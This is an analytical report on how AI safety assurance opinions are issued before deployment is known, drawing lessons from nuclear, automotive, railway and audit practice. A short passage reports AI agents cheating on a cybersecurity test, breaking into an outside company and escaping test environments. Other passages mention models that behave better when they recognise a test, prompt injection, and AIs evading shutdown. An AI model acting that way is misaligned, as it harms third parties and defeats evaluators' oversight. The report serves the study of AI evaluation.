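# The reliability of AI safety assurance opinions issued before the deployment context is known

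## What is a safety assurance opinion, and why is it given before the deployment is known?

A safety assurance opinion is an evaluator's stated judgement, meant for others to rely on, that a claim about an AI model's safety holds to a given degree of confidence. The claim may be that the model cannot give useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, or that it stays within the permissions its users give it. Specialist non-profits, consulting firms, government institutes and teams inside the companies that train the models do this kind of work. Company boards, regulators, insurers, and businesses that want to build products on the model depend on the judgement, but most of them never see the tests behind it.

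Safety assurance opinions follow the practice in accounting, where an auditor's opinion lets investors trust a company's accounts without inspecting the books themselves. A financial auditor reviews a year that has already ended, but AI developers often want a judgement on a new model shortly before its release, when nobody can yet list who will use it, with which tools, or for what.

### Test results, opinions, certificates and release decisions

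An assurance opinion draws on test results and feeds into a release decision, and it is easy to take for a certificate.

| | Content | Who produces it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | What the model did on certain tasks under certain conditions | The developer's staff or an outside evaluator | Safety teams and evaluators |
| Assurance opinion | A judgement that a safety claim holds, with a degree of confidence | An evaluator, preferably independent of the developer | Boards, regulators, insurers, customers |
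| Certificate | A finding that a product or organisation met published requirements | A certification body | Buyers and regulators |
| Release decision | Whether to make the model available, to whom, and with which safeguards | The developer's management | Customers and the businesses that build on the model |

An assessor needs an argument to get from a test result to an opinion. Suppose a model solves 9 of 50 hacking exercises. To conclude that it is too weak to help a criminal, the assessor must also know how closely the exercises resemble real attacks and how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance. A certificate leaves less to judgement because its requirements are already written down, but those requirements may not cover whether the model is safe. A company can hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and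 still release a dangerous model, because the standard covers the organisation's procedures.

The developer makes the release decision and may weigh revenue and competitors alongside safety. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing and fixes before this decision.

The vocabulary is not settled. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or its developer, "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, and "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such examinations, so they have a stake in the field's growth. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim,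 Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" for a narrower, mostly retrospective check of outcomes, and "assurance" for work that also covers how people designed and built the system. Readers of an AI report labelled an "audit" should therefore check what the evaluator did.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have a fixed way of expressing how much confidence a conclusion carries. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the international rules, and its general standard for matters other than historical accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion that raises the intended users' confidence in some piece of information. The intended users must include someone besides the party responsible for the subject, so an assessment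 that a developer writes only for itself would not qualify.

An engagement then aims for one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion in positive form, stating that the information complies with the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), written by IAASB staff, describes reasonable assurance as "high but not an absolute level" and limited assurance as substantially lower.

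Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to AI with a four-level scale. Their sample conclusion for the lowest level, limited assurance, is worded negatively: in three weeks of testing through the model's public programming interface, the evaluators found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The sample conclusion for the next level is positive: the evaluators reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company had followed its release procedure.

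Both levels describe the evaluator's grounds for a conclusion, not how safe the model is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could reach high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

According to the IAASB staff, an accountant may also take on an engagement only where suitable criteria exist, such as a reporting framework from a recognised body. AI evaluators mostly cannot meet this precondition yet. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with AI companies or for what their reports include. When an evaluator writes "limited assurance" about an AI model, the term therefore lacks the fixed meaning that the accountants' rules give it.

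### Model, system and deployment

It matters a great deal whether the opinion is about a model or a system. A model is the trained neural network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes a system as a model with a user interface, data connections and safety filters added. The paper also includes the place of use in the system. This report treats that separately as the deployment context, which means the users, tasks, tools, permissions, safeguards, organisation and scale involved in a model's actual use.

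Three companies could use the same model to build a spam filter, a customer-service chatbot and a tool that sorts job applications. The EU's AI Act treats these products differently. The European Commission lists spam filters among uses of minimal or no risk and wants chatbots to make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. Its *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and that the requirements for a system depend on its risk level. The same kind of error by the model could misfile a message in the spam filter or keep somebody from getting a job in the application sorter.

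Deployments of a single system differ too. One employer may have a recruiter read every application that the tool ranks low, while another lets the tool send rejections without human review. Nobody could learn how an employer will use the tool from the model, or even from the tool as its maker sells it.

Hurel and colleagues describe two layers of duties in the EU's AI Act. High-risk systems must undergo conformity assessments, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have separate evaluation duties. An opinion on a model belongs to the second layer, so a favourable one does not show that a high-risk system built on that model would pass its conformity assessment.

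### Why not wait until the use is known?

If so much depends on the deployment, an evaluator could simply decline to judge until there is one. Four things stand in the way.

There would be too many deployments to judge each one separately. The European Commission notes that general-purpose models form the basis of a range of downstream systems, and Brundage and colleagues contrast this with cars and aircraft, which entered use in fairly well-defined domains. Developers are putting frontier models, the most capable ones, into many sectors at once. An improvement to the model reaches every product built on it, which is a good reason to assess the model first. If every customer had to assess the model from scratch, each would repeat the same tests for dangerous capabilities, probably less well.

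The developer also has to decide now whether to release the model, hold it back or restrict it, and each option rests on some view of the model's safety, even if nobody has written it down. The early opinion is often hurried too, though it doesn't have to be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

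Customers cannot inspect most of the most capable models. A business sends requests and gets answers back, but has no access to the network's parameters, the training data or the record of past failures. Some of this is confidential for good reasons, and much of it takes an expert to read. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. That seems right, at least for hidden or rare behaviour that a customer's own trials would be unlikely to reveal.

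Finally, harm can begin before a model has any customers, because developers use their own models internally, often in less restricted versions. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and how Anthropic's models got from test environments into the systems of outside organisations. An opinion issued on release day would have come too late for either incident. Outside assessors have accordingly started to examine models earlier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's first agreements for embedded assessment concentrate on models during training and internal use.

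This last reason differs from the others. For internal use, the deployment context is the developer's own premises, so the evaluator knows it or could find it out. Uncertainty about future users therefore affects this part of an early opinion much less than the rest.

### The safety case

To argue for release, a developer can present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how one would work for an advanced model. The developer writes it, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator uses it to decide whether the release goes ahead. The system is presumed unsafe unless the argument is convincing. An assurance opinion may be the reviewer's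 judgement on the safety case or on a single claim within it.

A safety case has four parts, and Buhl and colleagues sketch each for an imaginary model.

- **Scope:** anyone with a free online account can reach the model through a programming interface, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and added tools. Once the model's abilities outgrow that allowance, the developer must write a new case.
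- **Objectives:** the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million.
- **Arguments:** the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tries, because it stays below a series of capability limits.
- **Evidence:** test reports, expert consultation on where the limits should lie, and findings from outsiders who attacked the system on purpose.

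Safety cases have critics even in the industries that already use them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases give false comfort because good ones are very hard to write and review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

A safety case has to name its operational context, but Buhl and colleagues write that for a general-purpose model, this will often be widespread deployment with open-ended use. Such a broad description lets the developer formally meet the requirement before the deployment is known, but it hardly helps the employer with the CV-sorting tool. The safety objective doesn't cover the employer's problem either, because it concerns events with a thousand deaths, which are far more severe than a tool wrongly rejecting a thousand applicants.

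### From the general answer to the particular one

The evaluator concludes, roughly, that the safety claim holds wherever certain conditions are met. The user wants to know whether it holds in a particular deployment, so someone must also establish that the deployment meets those conditions. The evaluator usually cannot do this, having never seen the deployment. The deployer has the facts but may not know which of them matter. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the settings of the test.

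A user who relies on an opinion can therefore go wrong in two ways.

The general judgement may be mistaken, for example because the evaluator missed a capability or because the model recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. In accounting, the IAASB calls this kind of risk "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information contains a material error. The definition covers wrongly reassuring conclusions but not false alarms.

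The judgement may also be sound but not apply to the deployment. For example, the evaluator may have tested the model with its filters on and without access to email, while the customer has switched the filters off and connected a mailbox. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for treating the assessment of one part as if it settled the risk of the whole. A judgement can also go out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that reviews of models give a stronger direct signal on dangerous capabilities than reviews of systems or company governance, but also go out of date faster.

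It helps to separate the probability that the general judgement is sound, *p*, from the probability that a given deployment meets its conditions, *q*. If the two are independent, the user can be at least *p* × *q* confident that the claim holds in that deployment. This is a minimum because the claim may also happen to hold outside its conditions. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.7, both invented figures, the product is about 0.67. The evaluator's degree of assurance concerns only *p*. Repeating the same tests raises *p* but not *q*. To raise *q*, the evaluator has to cover more settings, or someone who knows the deployment has to check it against the conditions, which is possible only if the evaluator wrote them down.

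## How do other industries approve a product before its place of use is known?

Nuclear regulators, carmakers, railway engineers and accountants all judge things before they know exactly where or how someone will use them. In each scheme, one party writes down the assumptions behind the early judgement, and another later checks whether the real place of use fits them. The schemes differ in who does the later check and whether that person can block the use.

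| | Judged early | Left for later | Who closes the gap | If an assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor design in Great Britain | Whether the design could be safe on a typical site | The real site, the operator's organisation, details of equipment | The company that holds the site licence, supervised by the regulator | More safety analysis or a redesign |
| Car component under ISO 26262 | Whether the part meets safety requirements that its maker assumed | Whether those are the requirements of a real car | The company that builds the part into a vehicle system | The company analyses the mismatch and, if it matters, changes the part or the system |
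| Railway signalling under EN 50129 | Whether a product, and then a type of use, is safe under listed conditions | The layout and operation of one line | The team responsible for that line, checked by an independent assessor | The line's safety case stays incomplete |
| Outsourced service with a SOC report | Whether the provider's own controls work | Controls on the customer's side | The customer, sometimes with its auditor | The customer cannot rely on the affected part of the opinion |

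### A reactor without a site

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Great Britain, and the Environment Agency developed the generic design assessment in 2006 to examine a reactor design before anyone had picked a site or an operator. The assessment is voluntary, so a company may apply for a site licence with a design that has never gone through it, though the government expects designers to use it. It appeals to designers because changing a reactor on paper costs far less than changing a half-built plant.

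ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024) sets out three steps. The designer and the regulator spend about 12 months agreeing on the scope. Inspectors then spend another 12 months looking for "showstoppers" that would rule the design out, and then about 24 months examining the safety and security arguments in detail. They read only a sample of the documents.

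Since there is no real site, the designer describes an imaginary one, called the generic site envelope. According to ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the envelope should cover:

- the type and capacity of the heat sink, such as the sea or a river, that takes away the plant's waste heat
- the type and reliability of the connection to the electricity grid
- the number of people living nearby and how they are distributed
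- external hazards and how they may change over the plant's life, for instance through a rise in sea level
- the distance from the reactor to the boundary fence and the expected weather, which the designer needs for calculating radiation doses outside the site.

The designer may make the envelope broad or narrow, provided it is unambiguous. A broad envelope covers more sites but requires the design to withstand worse conditions. ONR also wants the designer to understand how sensitive the plant is to the size of each external hazard, because someone will later have to compare the envelope closely with a real site.

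If the assessment goes well, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. This means ONR is confident that the design can be built and operated acceptably safely and securely on a site within the envelope, subject to site-specific assessment and licensing. The confirmation is not legally binding and does not guarantee a licence. It lasts ten years, but ONR would reconsider it sooner if new information undermined the original assessment. ONR also promises not to assess the same matters again at the site stage unless the designer or operator makes changes that affect them. Without that promise, designers would have little reason to seek early assessment.

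ONR sorts unresolved points into two categories. An *Assessment Finding* is a point where the general argument is good enough but more evidence must come later, for example because it depends on the site, on how the operator organises its staff, or on tests that need a partly built plant. A *GDA issue* is a significant but resolvable shortfall. While GDA issues remain open, the designer can get only an interim confirmation, and the regulator will not consider allowing construction to start. So a designer cannot simply relabel a design weakness as a matter for the site team.

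The UK HPR1000, a reactor that Chinese and French companies proposed for Bradwell-on-Sea in Essex, shows how much work an assessment can take. Its assessment began in January 2017 and ended with a confirmation in early 2022, and more than 40 ONR specialists worked on the final step alone. ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) records over 900 technical meetings, 1,681 queries to the designers and 56 potential shortfalls that needed new work. The designers made 95 modifications as a result. ONR concluded that the reactor could be built and operated with acceptable safety and security on a site within the envelope, provided that a future licensee resolved 243 Assessment Findings.

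ONR reports that in earlier assessments, designers had difficulty producing a safety case that a future operator could take over. It now expects designers to give each assumption a unique identifier, grade it by its importance for safety, and merge all assumptions into a single consistent set. In a finding in *Management systems for the UK HPR1000 design*, the Environment Agency also requires the future operator to set up arrangements for managing the assumptions, commitments and findings it inherits.

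If the actual site falls outside the envelope, the applicant must show that the plant is still acceptable there, which may take further analysis or a redesign. Even with a licence, the licensee needs ONR's specific permission before it starts any construction that matters for nuclear safety.

A designer can also make the plant depend less on the site. Rolls-Royce SMR, which is developing a smaller reactor, plans to put the reactor building on bearings that isolate it from ground movement in an earthquake. World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026) reports that a contractor has finished a demonstration version of the pedestal for these bearings.

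In practice, the general and site-specific assessments can overlap. *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* gave December 2026 as the planned end of the detailed assessment, but according to the Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026), the public consultation for this step will not open until February 2027. Rolls-Royce SMR signed a contract in April 2026 to begin site-specific design for Wylfa in Wales. The site team may therefore be working from a generic case that is still changing.

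### A car part without a car

ONR declines to assess an important safety system separately from the rest of a plant, explaining that it is not in a position to qualify components "which may be used in a range of applications". The car industry depends on such components. For example, a chip maker may sell the same chip to a dozen carmakers for steering, braking and airbags.

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers following it normally start with a function of a particular vehicle, such as power steering. They work out what could go wrong and rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it, and how well a driver could control it. They combine these ratings into a level from A to D, with D the most demanding, and use it to derive requirements for every part. A chip maker without a customer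 cannot start this way, so the standard also allows a "safety element out of context", a safety-related part developed without a specific vehicle function in mind.

Suppose that a company designs a chip that might end up in power steering. (The details are invented.) The work would go as follows.

1. The company assumes what a steering system will demand of the chip. It supposes that the requirements will be at level D, that a fault lasting less than 10 milliseconds does no harm, and that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding.
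2. It designs and tests the chip against these assumed requirements.
3. It lists the assumptions in a safety manual that it supplies with the chip.
4. The company that builds the steering system analyses the hazards of the real vehicle and compares the resulting requirements with the manual.

The maker's judgement that the chip is suitable for level D covers only the work up to the safety manual. It applies to the chip and the assumed requirements, not to any particular steering system.

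The steering company must check that each of the chip maker's assumptions is true in its vehicle, for example that the board has the separate restart circuit. It must also check that the requirements the chip maker assumed include all of the vehicle's actual requirements. If the steering needs protection against a hazard the chip maker didn't consider, that hazard won't be in the manual, so the company won't find the gap by checking each item there.

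When something doesn't match, the companies analyse what the difference would do. If they conclude that it doesn't affect safety, they change nothing. Otherwise they change the vehicle system, perhaps by adding a monitoring circuit, or they change or replace the chip. Under ISO 26262 the companies make this decision, subject to reviewers who must be more independent at higher levels. This is a weaker check than a nuclear regulator's permission, but the company that resolves the mismatch also builds the system and has the engineers to do it.

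### From a signalling product to a single line

Railway signalling engineers add a stage between approving a product and approving its use at a particular site. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling systems, provides for three kinds of safety case. An axle counter, which counts wheels into and out of a stretch of track to establish whether the track is empty, can illustrate them.

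- The **generic product** safety case is about the device wherever anyone installs it. The manufacturer argues that it counts wheels reliably enough within certain limits of train speed, wheel size and temperature.
- The **generic application** safety case is about a type of use, such as axle counters at stations that follow one country's signalling rules.
- The **specific application** safety case is about one installation, for instance a particular station with its own track layout. It has to cover both the design for that station and what the builders actually put in the ground.

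Each safety case lists its safety-related application conditions, which must be met for its conclusion to hold. For the axle counter, one condition might be that staff reset the device only after confirming that no train is on the track. When one safety case builds on another, its authors must either show that they have met each inherited condition or add it to their own list.

For example, a manufacturer might list 30 conditions (the numbers here are invented). The engineers who write the generic application case meet 22 through their design and add 5 new ones, which leaves 13 for the team at the station. That team meets what it can by design and turns the rest into instructions for the people who will operate and maintain the equipment. Anyone can check the arithmetic and spot a dropped condition by its missing line.

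The middle stage saves a lot of work. If a railway has 200 similar stations, its engineers make one safety argument about how axle counters behave under the national rules, and each station's team addresses only what is specific to that station.

An independent assessor examines the safety cases. If a station cannot meet a condition, its team has to change the design, justify some other protection, or go back to the supplier. The weakness is that passing a condition on counts as dealing with it. A supplier can pass on a vague condition, such as requiring maintenance staff to prevent electrical interference, to people who have no practical way to comply. Every condition on the list would then count as dealt with, even though nobody had made the track safer.

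### An audit that depends on the customer

Companies hand over payroll, data storage and other work to outside providers. It would be wasteful for every customer to send its own auditors, so the provider hires one auditor and shares the report. In the United States, these reports are called System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports and follow rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect the customers' financial statements, and a SOC 2 report covers security and related matters such as availability and privacy. A Type 1 report of either kind covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

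Unlike a new reactor, the service usually has customers already, but the provider's auditor cannot see how each of them uses it. A payroll provider may encrypt its data and check every calculation, but if a customer never cancels a departed payroll clerk's account, that clerk can still log in and change salaries.

The provider therefore lists "complementary user entity controls", which it assumed its customers would operate when it designed its own controls. A typical example is cancelling the accounts of people who leave. The auditor states in the opinion that the provider's controls achieve their objectives *if* the customers' controls also work, and that the audit did not examine the customers' controls. A similar condition can apply to the provider's subcontractors. If the payroll company rents its servers from a cloud company, the auditor may leave the cloud company's controls unexamined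 and make the opinion conditional on those controls working too.

Each customer is responsible for operating the controls on the list. For a SOC 1 report, the auditor of the customer's accounts should find out which of these controls matter and whether the customer has put them in place. A business that reads a SOC 2 report only to decide whether to buy a service may have nobody to make these checks, and can easily file the report without reading the list.

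A failure on the customer's side does not make the auditor's opinion on the provider wrong. The payroll company's controls may be working as described while the former clerk raises a friend's salary. The provider's auditor will probably never hear of it, and the report stays in circulation unchanged for the customers whose controls do work. Of the four schemes, this one seems closest to how businesses buy AI models today, and it gives the early assessor the least influence over what happens later.

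### Ariane 5: an assumption that nobody checked again

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The European Space Agency and the French space agency set up an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure*, published that July, traced the loss to software that had worked well on the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4.

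The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. One of its routines aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let this routine run for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that they could restart an interrupted countdown without a realignment lasting 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the routine to run after lift-off, but the developers kept this feature, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

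The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, so a larger value would cause an error. The developers had found seven variables with this risk and protected four of them. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected to limit the computer's workload and because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that these values were physically limited or had a large margin.

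Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster. Some 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the value became too large and the inertial unit shut itself down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

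The horizontal velocity limit was a *load-bearing assumption*, a condition whose failure changes the conclusion. The engineers had made it knowingly, and several parties had agreed to it. But the board found no justification for it in the source code and thought the volume of documentation had hidden it from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial system, so the people who knew about the limit had no reason to compare it with the new flight path.

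Full-system simulations with the real inertial units could still have caught the problem, but the engineers used a software model of the units instead, partly because the units had already passed their own qualification. The earlier approval was thus one reason for not running the test that would have shown it no longer applied. The board recommended that the project identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and check these assumptions against the limits on the equipment's use.

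Under the railway rule, the velocity limit would have been a numbered condition that the Ariane 5 team had to fulfil or pass on. The rule could have saved the rocket only if someone had written the limit down as a condition. The Ariane 4 engineers had no particular reason to do so, since no Ariane 4 could come near the limit.

### How well does the comparison fit AI?

Reactors, chips and axle counters have stable designs, mostly known ways of failing, and a limited range of uses. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI systems upset nearly all the premises of traditional safety cases. They acknowledge that engineers in the older industries already deal with probabilistic risk, human operators and gradual change in use, so some of the differences are only of degree. Where AI systems lack the features of the older products,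 each missing feature weakens a different part of the approval schemes.

A site envelope works because most of its conditions can be ranked from mild to severe. A plant that can withstand strong shaking can generally withstand weaker shaking, so a site with milder earthquakes is inside the envelope. Some conditions on an AI model can be ranked in the same way. A model that can only read a mailbox has fewer ways of causing harm than one that can also send messages. Tasks, however, have no such ranking. If an evaluator has tested a model on English contract law, no measurement shows whether Swahili questions about medicines fall inside or outside what the tests covered. An evaluator can therefore define a fairly clear envelope for tools, permissions and numbers of users, but only a vague one for the content of the work.

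**A list of conditions is worth having when the failure modes are known.** The maker of an axle counter knows from long experience how such devices fail and can write a condition for each case. Developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it, and they can't write a condition for a failure nobody has seen. Lee and colleagues give the example of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will process, and note that such behaviour comes to light only in testing that resembles deployment. A deployer who meets every listed condition has therefore learned less than a station team would, and still has to look for problems that aren't on the list.

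**An early judgement stays valid when the design is stable.** ONR can promise not to repeat its work because the reactor that is built will be the one it assessed, apart from recorded changes. When the design changes, ONR reassesses the affected parts and any effects on other parts. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications rely on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. Even with notice, it would be hard to tell which parts of the old assessment still apply, since retraining can alter behaviour that seems unrelated to the purpose of the update. A confirmation for a reactor design lasts ten years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

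The practices that carry over to AI are mostly record-keeping, because record-keeping requires no theory of how the product fails. An AI evaluator can number the conditions on its opinion, as ONR expects of reactor designers, and include them in the sentence that states the opinion, as a SOC auditor does. Businesses further down the supply chain can follow the railway rule and account for each condition they inherit. They can also make the car industry's two-way comparison and check what their product needs that the evaluator never considered. The railway's middle stage could also work for AI, at least for common uses. One safety case for drafting letters in hospitals might serve many hospitals that use the same software in similar ways.

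The distinction between Assessment Findings and GDA issues may be especially useful for AI. An opinion can list both "we could not test this without knowing the customer's tools" and "the model failed this test, but a filter should catch it" as conditions. Only the first results from not knowing the deployment. The second is a known weakness, and a strict evaluator would withhold a final opinion until the developer had dealt with it.

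Recording an approval's conditions does not give anyone the power to stop a deployment. ONR's 243 findings carry weight because the licensee will need ONR's permission to build. The NHS's clinical safety standards and the EU's AI Act place some duties on organisations that deploy AI, but a typical business that adds a model to its software is accountable to no one for meeting the evaluator's conditions. It can ignore them, just as the reader of a SOC 2 report can ignore the list of controls that customers are expected to operate.

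ONR refuses to assess a partial design if its safety relies on systems outside the agreed scope, because it considers such an assessment meaningless. A claim that a model will not harm patients looks very much like such a partial design when the protection comes from filters and staff that each hospital will provide for itself. On ONR's reasoning, the evaluator should decline to assess that claim. An evaluator could reasonably assess a claim that the model lacks the knowledge to help build a weapon, because that depends much less on what the customer adds.

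## How do auditors state what a judgement about an AI model depends on?

An evaluator who does not know how people will use a model can still give a definite judgement by stating their assumptions about that use as conditions. Such a conditional opinion holds only if the conditions are true. Accountants have standard forms for expressing doubt and for judging forecasts, and a few AI evaluators have started to publish the assumptions behind their conclusions.

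### A specimen opinion

Take an invented example. A company is about to release a model, M, which reads documents, drafts replies and sometimes updates records. An independent evaluator has tested M without knowing who will buy it, and writes:

> **Opinion on model M**
>
> We conclude with 95% confidence that M takes an unauthorised consequential action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, provided that (1) the model's weights are the same as those we tested; (2) the developer's safety filters are on; (3) nobody has fine-tuned the model; (4) the users resemble those in our tests, who were office staff writing in English with no wish to make M misbehave; and (5) about 1% of tasks allow M to change records. We based this on simulated office tasks that we ran ourselves and on the developer's statement, which we did not check, that customers will get the same filters as we did. The opinion applies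 to M as an assistant for handling documents and records, and it expires six months after its date. It does not cover the accuracy of M's answers, deliberate misuse by users, or M working with other AI agents.

The claim is about unauthorised consequential actions, which people can count. An action is consequential here if it changes a stored record, such as by deleting a customer's file, and unauthorised if neither the user nor the organisation's rules allow it. If the evaluator had written that M is "safe for office work", readers would have had to guess which harms that covered.

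The 95% applies only where the conditions hold, and leaves out the chance that one of them fails in a particular company.

In the paragraph on evidence, the evaluator lists its own tests separately from any developer representation. A developer representation is a statement of fact by the developer that the evaluator relies on and may not have checked. If the developer shipped weaker filters than it supplied for testing, the evaluator would have tested a different product from the one on sale.

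The judgement depends on all five conditions, and the last is the least obvious. M can damage a record only in a task that lets it make changes, so it has far more chances to do harm when most of a customer's tasks allow them. The rate could then exceed the limit even if M behaves exactly as it did in the tests.

Conditions 1 and 3 overlap but are not duplicates. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, normally changes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But the developer can also put new weights behind an old product name, without the customer fine-tuning anything. And some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights alone and add a small set of new ones. A customer who used such a method could truthfully report that the weights had not changed while running a model that nobody had evaluated.

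The scope of applicability covers the models, settings and period for which the evaluator stands behind the opinion. The expiry date accounts for changes that no condition mentions, such as newly discovered ways of tricking the model. The exclusions keep readers from applying the opinion to things the evaluator didn't assess. For example, if M invents a figure in a financial summary, the opinion is still correct, because the evaluator never judged the accuracy of M's answers.

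### How accountants express doubt

Most company accounts receive an unqualified opinion, which the international standards now call "unmodified". This means the auditor has concluded that the accounts are free of material errors, which are errors large enough to influence the people who use them. ISA 705, another IAASB standard, covers cases where the auditor cannot reach that conclusion. The form of the opinion then depends on whether the accounts are wrong or the evidence is missing, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

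| | The effect is material but confined | The effect is material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has enough evidence, and the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor who finds that a company has overvalued its inventory may approve the accounts "except for" that item. If the company has left a subsidiary out of its accounts, the error may affect every total, and the auditor gives an adverse opinion that the accounts as a whole are wrong. An auditor who could check neither the inventory nor the money that customers owe may have to disclaim, which means giving no opinion.

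A qualified opinion is easy to confuse with a conditional one. An auditor qualifies an opinion because of a problem in the thing being examined, while a condition concerns a fact outside the examination. Suppose the evaluator of M found that the filters often failed on long documents. The evaluator should report this in a qualification, even if it also restricts the scope to short documents. If it only added a sixth condition, that all documents are short, the opinion would be true but would present a known weakness as a gap in knowledge about the deployment.

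The IAASB has a separate standard, ISAE 3400, for statements about the future, such as a company's expected profits. It distinguishes a *forecast*, which is based on what managers expect to happen, from a *projection*, which is based at least partly on hypothetical assumptions that managers do not necessarily expect to come true. A company might prepare a projection to show what it would earn if it entered a new line of business.

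The accountant then treats the assumptions, the calculation and the outcome differently:

- On the assumptions, the accountant gives only limited assurance, reporting that nothing suggests they are an unreasonable basis for the figures. Hypothetical assumptions need no supporting evidence, but they must suit the purpose of the projection and must not be clearly unrealistic.
- On the calculation, the accountant gives a positive opinion that the figures follow properly from the assumptions.
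- On the outcome, the accountant gives no opinion, and warns that actual results will probably differ from the figures, perhaps by a lot.

If an important assumption gives no reasonable basis for the figures, the accountant must issue an adverse opinion or withdraw from the work.

This seems to suit early opinions on AI better than the ordinary audit does. The evaluator of M may have strong grounds for saying that the rate will stay below the limit *if* the users resemble those tested, but hardly any for saying that the users will resemble them. A single confidence level would hide this difference.

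### METR's six-month projection

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, used a similar structure in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It considered the danger that AI systems might speed up AI research more than tenfold, and the danger that they might become able to acquire resources, run independently of humans and evade shutdown. Both dangers could arise inside OpenAI before a model's release, so METR wanted its judgement to cover the models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months as well as the one it had tested.

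The measure of ability is a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The projection then took three steps.

1. The evaluators resampled their data many times. Each sample gave one plausible growth rate for the time horizons of OpenAI's models and one plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
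2. They extended each sample into the future at its own growth rate. They started the clock 60 days early, because OpenAI might have been using a similarly capable model internally before the release.
3. For each future date, they took the value that 97.5% of the samples stayed below.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought that most other ways of extrapolating from the same data would stay under 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its limit. A model at that limit would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert programmer longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game by interacting with it. Because of this, and because AI agents tend to do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, the evaluators judged both dangers unlikely.

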